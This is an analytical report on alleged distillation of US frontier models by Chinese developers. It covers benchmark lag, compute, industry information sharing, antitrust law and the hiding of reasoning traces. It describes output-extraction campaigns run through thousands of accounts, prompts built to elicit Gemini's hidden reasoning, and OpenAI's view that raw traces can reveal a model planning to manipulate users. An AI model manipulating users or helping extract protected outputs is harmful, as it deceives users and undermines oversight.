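Moonshot's public explanation has been that it makes do with fewer chips. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum early in 2026 that the company couldn't "simply scale up compute" and so had concentrated on research and efficiency. Zhang said this months before the accusation, so it was not a response to it. Moonshot's launch post mentions tests on Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, and on another manufacturer's chips, but those tests don't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3.

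If Kratsios is right about the servers, the case that copying explains K3 is weaker. Access to many more advanced chips would have let Moonshot train a larger model and give it more practice, and both would have improved K3 without copying Fable 5.

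## How far behind are the followers, and how much does copying explain?

By most public measures, the best open-weight and Chinese models trail the leaders by three to seven months. Tests with secret questions suggest a gap of eight to ten months. Copying probably helps explain why the gap is so short, but the accused companies have not published the experiment that would show how much it contributes.

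### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's new model and counting the time between the two releases. Many estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, according to SCSP. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

K3 shows how much depends on the details. It scored 157.3 in a 2026 list of scores from Epoch AI. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 and which scored 158.6. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 133 days later. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

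| Choice | Count from | Count to | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ECI scores at face value | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | Announcement, 16 July | 133 days |
| Wait until anyone can download the model | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | Weights, 27 July | 144 days |
| Treat ECI scores that are too close to separate as ties | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | Announcement, 16 July | 84 days |
| Use a different index | 23 April | Weights, 27 July | 95 days |

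The third row allows for error in the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than K3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model clearly better than K3, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

The last row comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The choice of index matters even more for DeepSeek's R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind because o1-preview had already reached R1's level on that index. On the ECI, R1 scored between o1-preview and the full o1, so its lag was only 34 days.

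### Why the averages disagree

An average over many models is less sensitive to such accidents, but it still depends on the rules. Epoch AI has published several:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap in ECI points | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the leaders | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 | No statistically significant difference |
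| Open-weight models and the leaders | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 | The leader is not significantly better |
| The same, with a stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months | 8 | A higher score |
| Chinese and US models | From 2023 | 7 months | Not given | A score within one point |

The first average, which Epoch AI rounds to three months, has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

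This is a generous test, and it explains most of the difference between four months and a simpler estimate. Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a gap of 8 points equals

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

The stricter rule gives six months, which is much closer. The remaining difference arises because the leaders advance in jumps rather than at a steady 14 points a year.

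The seven-month average lag for Chinese models includes an early period when they were much further behind. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has since been as short as four months. Meta's Llama models kept the average lag for open-weight models shorter in that early period. Llama 3.1 roughly equalled the best closed model when it came out in July 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight comparisons measure almost the same thing.

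The gap in points and the lag in time can also move in opposite directions. The table below applies the face-value rule to successive open-weight models, using the ECI scores from 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | Points behind the leader | First leading model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | o1 | 34 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | o3 | 204 days |
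| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Moonshot's models fell further behind in points while their lag in days got shorter. The leaders were improving quickly, so each point represented less time. K3 then trailed by half as many points as GLM-5.2 had a month earlier.

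Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of months. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. But K3's ECI score was only 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's, and the leaders had passed K3's level more than four months earlier.

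ECI scores change as researchers add results and revise the scale. In October 2025, Moonshot's first K2 model was 9.3 points behind OpenAI's o3, but in the 2026 list the gap is 6.5 points. Comparing models over several years is also a problem because, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), every benchmark belongs to a particular era. On an old test, leaders and followers both approach full marks, so the gap disappears even if one model is much better at harder work.

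### Public tests probably flatter followers

Developers can practise for a public benchmark by training on similar problems or choosing whichever version of a model scores best. They may also fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Leaders do these things too, but followers have more to gain from a high score because they have fewer customers to vouch for them.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that the effect is large. The researchers divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. This gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't download. On both kinds, the gap was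 smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

The private benchmarks may exaggerate the difference. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores. Some leading developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The private tests also cover different skills. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning were private, so open-weight models may simply be weaker at reasoning. The true effect of secrecy could therefore be smaller than a doubling. However, Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own figures may understate the gap.

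Other evidence supports this. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated that the gap was holding steady at about six months. He noted complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model to do well on benchmarks, and argued that the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter to users. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking.

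High scores can also overstate what the leading models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

All these estimates also measure the lag from the date a leader releases a model. The leaders may have had the same abilities internally for months before release, and they don't release everything they build. A follower that looks four months behind the best public model could be much further behind the best private one.

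### Has the gap widened since July?

The followers have not fallen further behind in time, but they probably have in capability. In late October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In November Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

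On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, by Raschka's count. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A fair comparison with Kimi K3 therefore uses the same number of days after publication for both models. Twenty-nine days after Moonshot published K3's weights, K3 was 124 days behind the first leading model to reach its level, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro.

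Measured in points, however, the gap appears to have widened between September and December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and five points behind on the ECI on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra then raised the leading ECI score to 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was about nine points above K3. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the main index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis had revised that index since September, so the September and December gaps are not strictly comparable, but the revision probably does not account for the whole increase.

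The two results are compatible because the lag in days measures how long ago the frontier reached K3.1 Pro's level of ability. Nobody yet knows how long Fable 5.2's lead will last. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so if no open-weight model has matched it by about 10 February 2027, its lead will have lasted longer than the 93-day lag of early December.

### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

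The followers stay this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI. The difference is similar for individual models. OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, about 11 times the estimated 5.8 × 10^24 that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is too large for error alone to explain.

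Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to make up the difference: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

Epoch AI's analysis finds no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders. Necessity may make a follower more inventive, and a small company can take a risk that a leader would avoid on a training run costing many times more. DeepSeek, for example, designed an attention mechanism that needs less computation and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. But testing ideas also takes computing power. AI companies use most of theirs for experiments, and some inventions bring larger gains at a larger scale. Leaders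 can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the cost of living. Most of the major advances behind current models, including the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Replication spares a follower the work of finding out which ideas succeed, as it did for DeepSeek when it built R1 after o1, but the follower still has to carry out a new training run, which might take three months while the leaders move on. MiniMax and Z.AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research despite what they learn from the leaders. Leaders can also copy followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their methods and weights.

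### How much computing power distillation saves

Distillation is the most one-sided of the three routes, because a follower gains much more from a leader's outputs than the leader gains from the follower's. Epoch AI estimates that it saves several times the computing power, but probably not ten times. The analysis calls its evidence patchy and draws on three comparisons:

- After training on R1's outputs, small Qwen models reached scores on graduate-level science questions that would otherwise have taken several times as much initial training. On a mathematics test the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. So large a difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.
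- Olmo 3, a fully open model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so distillation accounts for a sixfold saving at most.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

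If distillation makes each unit of computing power go four times as far, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can train as if it had 40%, but the leader still has two and a half times that much.

The alleged campaigns were large enough to have had such an effect. If MiniMax's exchanges with Claude averaged about 10,000 tokens, 10 million of them would have supplied 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into its smaller models, so MiniMax could have collected more than enough text, however much of it the company used.

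The followers' models have clearly become more efficient, but it is harder to tell why. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 5% more computing power to train V3.2, released in December 2025, than to train the updated R1, released that May. V3.2 scored 4.5 points higher on the ECI. DeepSeek could have achieved this through better methods, more reinforcement learning, training on answers from American models, or all three. SCSP points out that benchmark results alone can't show how much of a company's progress came from distillation.

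### Is distillation the core of Chinese strategy?

In their September advisory, the US agencies called distillation "the core" of the six accused companies' strategy. An American official said industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other account gives Chinese engineers more credit.

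In February, Lambert thought that constant distillation of the best closed models probably explained much of how open-weight developers keep up, but he expected it to matter less as developers did more reinforcement learning. He later said that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers provides a much smaller share of a model's improvement after initial training than it used to. He now sees it mainly as a way to get started in a new field, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, on which American developers are far ahead.

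Lambert isn't neutral either, since he works on the Olmo models and calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates. K3.1 Pro still gives his argument some support. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports from Moonshot's announcement that the company built the model on the same base as K3 and gave it substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If that account is complete, reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement. But Moonshot could have also fine-tuned the model on newer Claude answers without mentioning it.

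The two views conflict less than they seem to. The agencies inferred the companies' intentions from the size of their campaigns, while Lambert estimates how much the finished models benefit. A company short of chips might put great effort into distillation because answers are cheap, and still get most of its model's ability from its own training. The importance of distillation may also have changed between 2024, when the agencies' account begins, and 2026.

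### What would settle the question

The best test would be to train two models from the same base with the same computing power, one with the rival's answers and one with the best replacements the developer could get elsewhere, perhaps from its own earlier model. Leaving the answers out without replacing them would overstate their value, because a developer that lost access to Claude would use something else. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 3-point difference between the two models would mean that the rival's answers had saved about two and a half months.

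None of the accused companies appears to have published such a comparison. The nearest public example is DeepSeek's test with R1 as the teacher, in which distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning alone on a small Qwen model. But the Qwen model was weak and learned from R1's full reasoning, while a frontier developer starts with a strong model and usually can't see the teacher's reasoning. Investigators with access to a company's training data could find out how much of it came from American models, but they would still need the second training run to measure the effect.

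Cutting off a distiller's access could be a rougher test. If the agencies are right, the accused companies should fall further behind in the months after American developers block them, while other followers should not. So far the blocks have not stopped enough distillation for this test to work. Anthropic exposed Moonshot's accounts in February and Moonshot came closer to the frontier in July, but American officials say it kept distilling throughout.

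The most useful evidence available now comes from comparing followers with one another. Any company can buy answers from the leading models, at least in small quantities or through resellers, yet followers' results vary widely. In Epoch AI's scores, the French company Mistral's Medium 3.5 had 142.5 points in April 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.0. Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI partly used OpenAI's models in training, and xAI has far more computing power than Moonshot. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing power used for xAI's Grok 4 is 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Yet Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 in July 2026, a week before Moonshot's K3 scored 157.3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leaders in early December, almost twice K3.1 Pro's lag.

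These companies differ in many ways, and nobody knows how much each of them distilled. But the comparison makes it unlikely that either a leader's answers or computing power alone is enough to bring a follower close to the frontier. Moonshot must also have been unusually good at using both.

A complete block on distillation would therefore probably lengthen the followers' lag without stopping them. It might also achieve less over time because, as Lambert notes, the best open-weight models are now good enough for developers to distil them instead of Claude or GPT.

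## Did rival developers cooperate against copying?

Some American developers did. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. As far as is publicly known, they only help one another detect distillers. They have not announced any agreement on safety standards or the pace of development in response to copying, and no Chinese developer takes part.

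### What the companies share

The forum already had a channel for such exchanges. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access), and dangerous capabilities (such as helping to make biological weapons). Only members can take part. There are now six: the four founders, Amazon and Meta.

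Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were using the forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to its February memo to Congress about DeepSeek. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes the plan as an announcement by all three companies, but in Bloomberg's account only OpenAI confirmed it. Some companies were comparing evidence earlier, since industry partners had backed up some of Anthropic's findings by February.

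The exchange was still narrow two months later. On 4 June the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He gave competition law as the reason, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

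Sharing information should help because distillers spread their requests over several providers so that no single company sees the whole operation, as the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in September. Suppose a reseller opens 100 accounts with each of three companies and pays for them all with the same 50 bank cards. Each company sees two accounts per card, which could easily be a couple sharing a card, but together the companies would see six.

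The companies could compare payment details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If two companies compute the same code, they have almost certainly received the same prompt, and they can find this out without showing each other the text. But changing a single word changes the whole code, so exact hashes would miss most of the tens of thousands of variations on one prompt that Anthropic saw. Patterns of behaviour are probably more useful.

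There is little public evidence of how well the sharing has worked. According to Anthropic's dates, the alleged Alibaba campaign began 16 days after Bloomberg's report and lasted more than six weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign that began in early July. The sharing therefore didn't deter these distillers, but it may have helped the companies catch them sooner. None of the companies is known to have published how many accounts it closed because of a competitor's warning.

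### Why company lawyers hesitate

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits.

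Rival developers could probably exchange narrow technical evidence about distillers lawfully under the rule of reason, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but lawyers have to examine each case. FDD notes that companies could get into legal trouble if they shared large amounts of customer data or other information that they use to set prices.

The table compares the likely position today with the position under a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026.

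| What the companies do | Likely position today | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of distillation | Probably lawful, but depends on the facts | Exempt if done in good faith and only for security |
| Share prices or costs as well | Risky | Not exempt |
| Agree to refuse the same customers | Could be an illegal boycott | Not exempt as information sharing |
| Agree to delay or restrict new models | Could be illegal per se | Exempt after written notice to the Justice Department, if done only to reduce a listed risk |
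| Each decide independently to delay a model | Little risk, because there is no agreement | No exemption needed |

A company that misjudges its legal position could face years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, will review a plan in advance, but this often takes months, and a security team that has just found a network of fraudulent accounts needs an answer much sooner. In late 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

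The people who blame competition law have reasons to emphasise it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) calls it a central obstacle, but its authors helped develop the proposed exemption. Companies might rather cite legal advice than admit they don't want to help a competitor. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. If the companies got clear legal protection and still shared little, those other motives would be the better explanation.

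### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies also once hesitated to warn one another about hackers because they feared breaking competition law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that competition law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and FDD notes that it left an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices.

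Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes without violating federal competition law. Congress wrote it with hacking in mind, and Just Security concludes that it does not cover the current AI risks. The sponsors of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) agree, and a summary from Senator Schiff's office contrasts the protection for sharing information about cyber threats with the lack of any equivalent for AI threats.

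The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap measure extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). In early November business groups were still pressing Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, was refusing to support a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. Both FDD and Just Security have suggested extending the law to AI companies when Congress renews it, so a dispute unrelated to distillation is delaying one way of dealing with it.

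AI companies and researchers have also asked for a new statement like the one from 2014. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote Just Security's articles, formally asked the Justice Department and the FTC for such a statement. When the agencies invited comments on new guidelines for collaboration in general, several groups asked for a section on AI safety and security. The White House had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by 4 August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and none appears to have followed since.

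The bill in the table, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would offer firmer protection. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House the same day. The Senate bill lists six kinds of risk, including distillation by entities that China controls, AI that helps to make weapons, and AI that escapes human oversight. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of these risks. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall.

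### An alliance against copiers

The companies found it easier to cooperate on detecting copying than they would on slowing development. Warning a competitor about a fraudulent account takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model, so a company that does it is hardly worse off if it gets nothing in return. But a developer that pauses while its competitor secretly continues could lose its place at the frontier.

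Still, the members' interests differ. A distiller blocked by one company may move to another, so each member gains from having better defences than the rest. Microsoft and Meta also signed Nvidia's July letter in defence of distillation. They could consistently help detect fraudulent accounts, but it would be harder for them to justify joining a broad campaign against distillation.

The alliance doesn't include every leading American developer either. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member of the forum, and neither are any startups, according to Just Security. Chinese companies allegedly distilled Grok too, so the forum's members lack one source of evidence about the same campaigns. Given Elon Musk's testimony about xAI, the developers outside the forum may include both victims of distillation and companies that practise it.

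An agreement among all rivals would have to include the copiers and limit what the leaders do, and the forum's exchange does neither. By slowing copying, it could even strengthen the leaders' motive to race, although there is no evidence that it has.

### Would the companies agree to slow down?

There is no public sign that rival developers made an agreement on safety standards or the pace of development that they linked to copying. Members of the forum do cooperate on safety research and risk management, but they began this work before the distillation campaigns of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested the safety of each other's models, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that competition law may discourage companies from testing unreleased models together.

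In June 2026, Anthropic made the clearest offer to slow down. Its research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic's reason was the prospect of AI that could design its own successors. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", so it proposed including well-funded developers in several countries and having each verify that the others had stopped.

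This is close to the agreement that the argument from mutual vulnerability predicts, but Anthropic did not say that copying had made its lead less valuable. It was worried about a shared danger and wanted followers included so that they couldn't overtake companies that had paused.

Even if the American developers all wanted to pause, competition law could make it hard for them to agree to do so. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was under control. A formal agreement to do this might count as an illegal limit on output. The scheme would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same independent auditor, but one company's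 failed test would still halt its competitors' work. Monitoring and penalties would make the pause more reliable but would also make it easier to prove that the companies had agreed to restrict competition.

A safety argument might not protect cooperating developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but a company could spend years in court before it knew. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would largely remove the problem, because developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring.

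One proposal does use copying as a reason for companies to restrict access to new models together. They could at first offer a new model only to trusted customers, which would delay distillers. Just Security explains why they would need to coordinate. If OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted a model for three months but Google immediately sold a comparable one to everyone, distillers could use Google's, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost sales for little benefit.

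The companies could use such a delay for more safety testing. But they could also keep developing new models and using them internally, so the plan would slow the spread of capabilities without necessarily slowing the race. Its main purpose would be to rebuild the American lead, so it is closer to coordination against copying than to an agreement on the pace of development. The bill would allow the plan after notice to the Justice Department. No group of developers is publicly known to have adopted it.

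### Chinese developers and the charge of exclusion

All six members of the forum are American, and there is no public sign that they have tried to negotiate with the Chinese companies they accuse. Anthropic has instead asked Congress for penalties. In a negotiation, the members could offer, for example, licensed access to their models' outputs in exchange for safety testing before a Chinese developer publishes its weights.

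Chinese critics see the arrangement as a way to shut out competitors. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the companies used a body for safety research to coordinate action against Chinese developers, which is outside its stated purpose. It warns against using security to exclude competitors. It also alleges a double standard, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained models on GPT outputs and the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

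The Cursor example is weak because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Musk's testimony about xAI would support the charge better, since Bloomberg reported that the companies' effort was directed at Chinese competitors. The criticism of the forum's purpose is partly right. The forum's 2025 agreement already covered unauthorised access to models, but the members said they would share information to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. Bloomberg reported that they also feared cheap imitations would take their customers.

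Some Western commentators have a related concern. ProMarket warned that a coalition like the one companies formed on security around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could become a front for an illegal cartel. The forum's reported exchange on distillation looks much more limited so far. Members share evidence, and each apparently still decides whom to serve. The charge of exclusion would be stronger if they began to make those decisions together. The Schiff–Banks bill tries to guard against abuse by exempting an action only if at most an "insubstantial part" of it serves another purpose. Companies might find that hard to prove, because blocking a distiller protects their sales as well as national security.

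## Did developers become more secretive or more open?

The American developers at the frontier became more secretive about their best models, while many of their followers, mostly in China, became more open. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stopped showing their models' full reasoning and grew stricter about who could buy access. Publishing weights became normal among Chinese developers, and OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models. Fear of copying explains some of the secrecy, but OpenAI was hiding reasoning traces before DeepSeek released R1.

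### How the leading companies closed up

When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's thoughts as factors in the decision. OpenAI argued that a trace can reveal a plan to manipulate the user only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make its traces look acceptable. Without that training, a trace may contain things that OpenAI wouldn't want customers to read, so OpenAI hid the raw traces.

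The programmer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on reasoning it had paid to develop (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). He disliked OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning because he builds software on language models and wants to see how they reach their answers. Developers who used o1 through the API still paid for the hidden tokens.

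R1 at first led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning. DeepSeek displayed R1's full reasoning, and users liked it. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, told users on Reddit that the company would soon reveal more of its models' reasoning, but that revealing all of it would help competitors distil them. A week later OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, but still withheld the raw traces. Weil's remark is OpenAI's clearest statement that it hid the traces partly to prevent distillation.

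In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the purpose was to reduce unsafe use of AI. OpenAI did not mention copying. A customer had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers might also have to pass the check to get summaries of its newest models' reasoning. That requirement makes more sense as a defence against distillers than against, say, fraudsters, who have little use for a summary of how a model solved a problem.

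OpenAI has since tightened the rule. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can now verify only one account or organisation. The company may also ask for tax numbers and business records and screen the applicant for risk, and its staff can't override a refusal. The alleged Alibaba campaign against Claude used almost 25,000 accounts, and would have needed as many people with valid documents if every account had to pass a check like this. But OpenAI requires verification only for certain products and models, and customers who fail keep the access they already had. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that the original check was a "baby step" and that relying on it would give companies a false sense of security.

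Google first removed Gemini's raw reasoning from the API, then in May 2025 replaced it with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers protested in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*. Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied that very few people read the reasoning in the consumer app, so summaries made the app a better product. He agreed that developers had good uses for the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He did not mention copying. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes how businesses could no longer follow the model's steps when their software went wrong.

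By February 2026 Google was protecting Gemini's reasoning traces. In a campaign of 100,000 prompts that Google reported that month, the sender told Gemini to reason in the language of the user's question. Google concluded that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems had detected the attempt in real time and kept the traces hidden. Summaries therefore protect Gemini now, though this doesn't prove that Google introduced them for that purpose.

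Anthropic made the same change in the same week of May 2025. Claude 3.7 had shown its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models gave most customers a summary. Anthropic said in its documentation that this prevented "misuse", which could include distillation.

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also become more secretive inside the company. Employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who had clearance for it, a practice known as "tenting". One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners and kept internal systems off the internet unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the changes sped up after R1 came out. They also slowed the work because teams found it harder to collaborate.

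The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and denied that they were a response to a particular incident. The dates partly support this, since OpenAI had used tenting while it developed o1, and two of the security appointments in the report, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the security chief Dane Stuckey, date from 2024. Fingerprint scanners also wouldn't stop distillation. CNAS (2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but that distillers don't need the weights. If R1 did lead OpenAI to tighten its internal security, it probably did so by making the company more worried about Chinese competitors in general.

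Anthropic was the first of these companies to mention distillation when restricting access. On 4 September 2025 it barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues mainly that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. It adds that they could use distillation to advance their own AI.

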